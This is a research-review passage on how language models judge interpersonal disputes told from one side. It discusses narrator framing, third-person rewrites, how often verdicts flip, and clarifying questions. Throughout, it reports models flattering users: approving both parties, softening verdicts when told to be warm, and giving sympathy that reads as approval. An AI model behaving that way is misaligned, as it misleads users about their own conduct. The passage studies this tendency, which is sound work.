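In one post, a man said he had questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a claim of innocence, three of the four blamed him, and Claude called him "paternalistic". The models may have treated his confidence as evidence about his character. That isn't absurd, but two people who behaved identically could then receive different verdicts because one sounded less humble.

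In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had a simulated poster describe the same facts of a conflict neutrally, with self-blame, or with grievances and justifications. Across seven older open models and 100 posts, the style didn't significantly change the final verdicts, but it did change the models' replies. For example, the models pushed back against warranted self-blame in 6% to 20% of replies to self-blaming posters, but in at most 5% of replies to the others.

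Samanta and colleagues also found that models judged the simulated poster less likely to be at fault when they chatted with the poster than when they read the facts without a conversation. After chatting, their errors in predicting the Reddit crowd's verdict were larger when the crowd blamed the poster and smaller when it didn't, so the average error changed little for most models.

### Retelling the story in the third person

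A neutral third-person account removes the loaded wording and no longer identifies the narrator as the user, but it keeps the narrator's selection of facts. If models still approve of both sides when each is judged from its own account, a tendency to agree with the user is unlikely to be the main reason.

Cheng and colleagues tried this because studies of factual questions, including *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), had found that models are less likely to go along with a mistaken belief when it isn't the user's own. It hardly helped on the paired disputes. GPT-4o's rate of double approval fell from 40% to 35%, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 67% to 68%. Most of these approvals therefore probably came from the content of the stories or from general leniency.

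Isley and colleagues used newer models and measured the direction of any change. They presented posts in the narrator's words and in a neutral third-person version, and another model judged which reply assigned the narrator more fault. Their score can be written as

S = ½ + (m − l)/2

where m is the share of disputes in which the third-person version led to more blame for the narrator, and l is the share in which it led to less. A score of 0.5 means that the model doesn't favor the narrator as a user, on average.

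GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so they assigned the narrator no less blame as a user than as a third person. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, meaning the third-person version led to more blame 12 percentage points more often than it led to less blame.

Changes in opposite directions cancel out, so verdicts may have changed even when the score is 0.5. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted every change, using all five of the forum's labels.

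| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Surface edits, such as a different location | 7.5% |
| Added persuasion, including the extra facts | 10.8% |
| First-person rewrite without the forum's jargon | 21.3% |
| Third-person rewrite | 27.3% |
| Same post, with the instructions moved to the system message | 22.5% |
| Same post, with the explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |

The models gave inconsistent verdicts on about 8% of posts when they judged the same text three times, so the surface edits had little or no effect of their own. The third-person rewrite had a large effect, but the first-person rewrite, which kept the user as the narrator, had nearly as large an effect. Most of the flips therefore seem to come from the rewriting and the loss of the forum's familiar format. The models also received instructions adapted to each format, and the last two rows show that changing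 only the instructions can flip more than a fifth of verdicts.

A neutral narrator therefore isn't a reliable fix. It can remove bias toward the user in models that have it, but it may also change other verdicts for no good reason, and it can't restore missing facts.

Separating the verdict from the tone seems to work better against excessive agreement. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to respond more receptively, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. This supports the suspicion that instructions to be warm can change verdicts. When Claude answered first, then revised only the tone, the score was 0.48. Gemini 3.7 Flash showed the same pattern.

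A model's reply also depends on whether the user asks for a verdict. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models only the story, without instructions, the share of replies that blamed the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. Many replies offered sympathy and practical advice instead. A user who tells a chatbot about a quarrel may take such a reply as approval, although the model might have blamed them if asked to judge.

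### Hearing the other party

A second account can supply what the first narrator left out. There is some reason to trust details that both accounts share, since the parties have opposing interests, and any conflicts show which facts to investigate. If the teenager writes that the fridge was empty and the mother writes that there was leftover pasta, the dispute depends largely on what was in the fridge.

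The experiments with flipped stories don't test this remedy, because the models judged each version separately and both came from one person's account. Cheng and colleagues did ask models to generate two opposite perspectives before answering. On posts where the crowd had blamed the narrator, GPT-4o's rate of accepting the narrator's framing then fell from 34 percentage points above that of human commenters to 16 points above.

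Prompting a model to imagine the other side can produce an objection it would otherwise have missed, but can't supply facts the narrator left out. The model's answer may also take on the imagined person's bias. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick rated a dilemma differently depending on whether they were instructed to imagine being the narrator or the narrator's opponent.

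### Questions for the narrator

Often the other party isn't available, so the checker can question only the narrator. The forum's INFO label exists for such questions. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) argues that moral advisers need to recognize when to gather more information before judging.

*ClarifyDelphi* (2022) describes a system that asks such questions about short descriptions of everyday situations. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding questions whose possible answers would lead the moral judgment system Delphi to different verdicts. They also released a dataset of more than 30,000 clarification questions.

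In the dinner example, suppose a checker estimates an 80% chance that the mother was wrong if there was no food in the house, and a 10% chance if there was plenty. Asking about food is useful because the two answers lead to estimates 70 percentage points apart. If the name of the bar doesn't affect the estimate, there is no reason to ask for it.

The first two questions generally covered the most important missing context. That is encouraging, since few people would answer twenty. But Delphi's situations were often only a few words long, so the most important questions were easy to identify. The posts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used had at least 1,000 characters and probably already contained the answers to many of the obvious questions. The remaining questions may concern facts that the narrator would rather not mention.

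Newer models don't seem to ask readily for more information when they have to give a verdict. The forum's labels included INFO, but under two versions of the instructions the models withheld a verdict on only 0.2% and 2% of unaltered posts. Without instructions, they withheld one in 21% of cases, though this figure includes replies that only gave advice. The models in Samanta and colleagues' study could talk to the poster, but the simulation revealed facts in a fixed order, so good questions couldn't uncover anything the original post had left out. Cheng and colleagues leave follow-up questions to future work and warn that asking for clarification every time would annoy users.

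A fair test would give a model the narrator's account, let it ask two or three questions, and have someone who knows the full facts answer them. A second version could have the narrator answer, since narrators have a stake in the verdict. Questions should help even then, because a teenager who left out the pasta without lying would have to lie to answer "no" when asked whether there was any food, and the cousin could contradict that answer.
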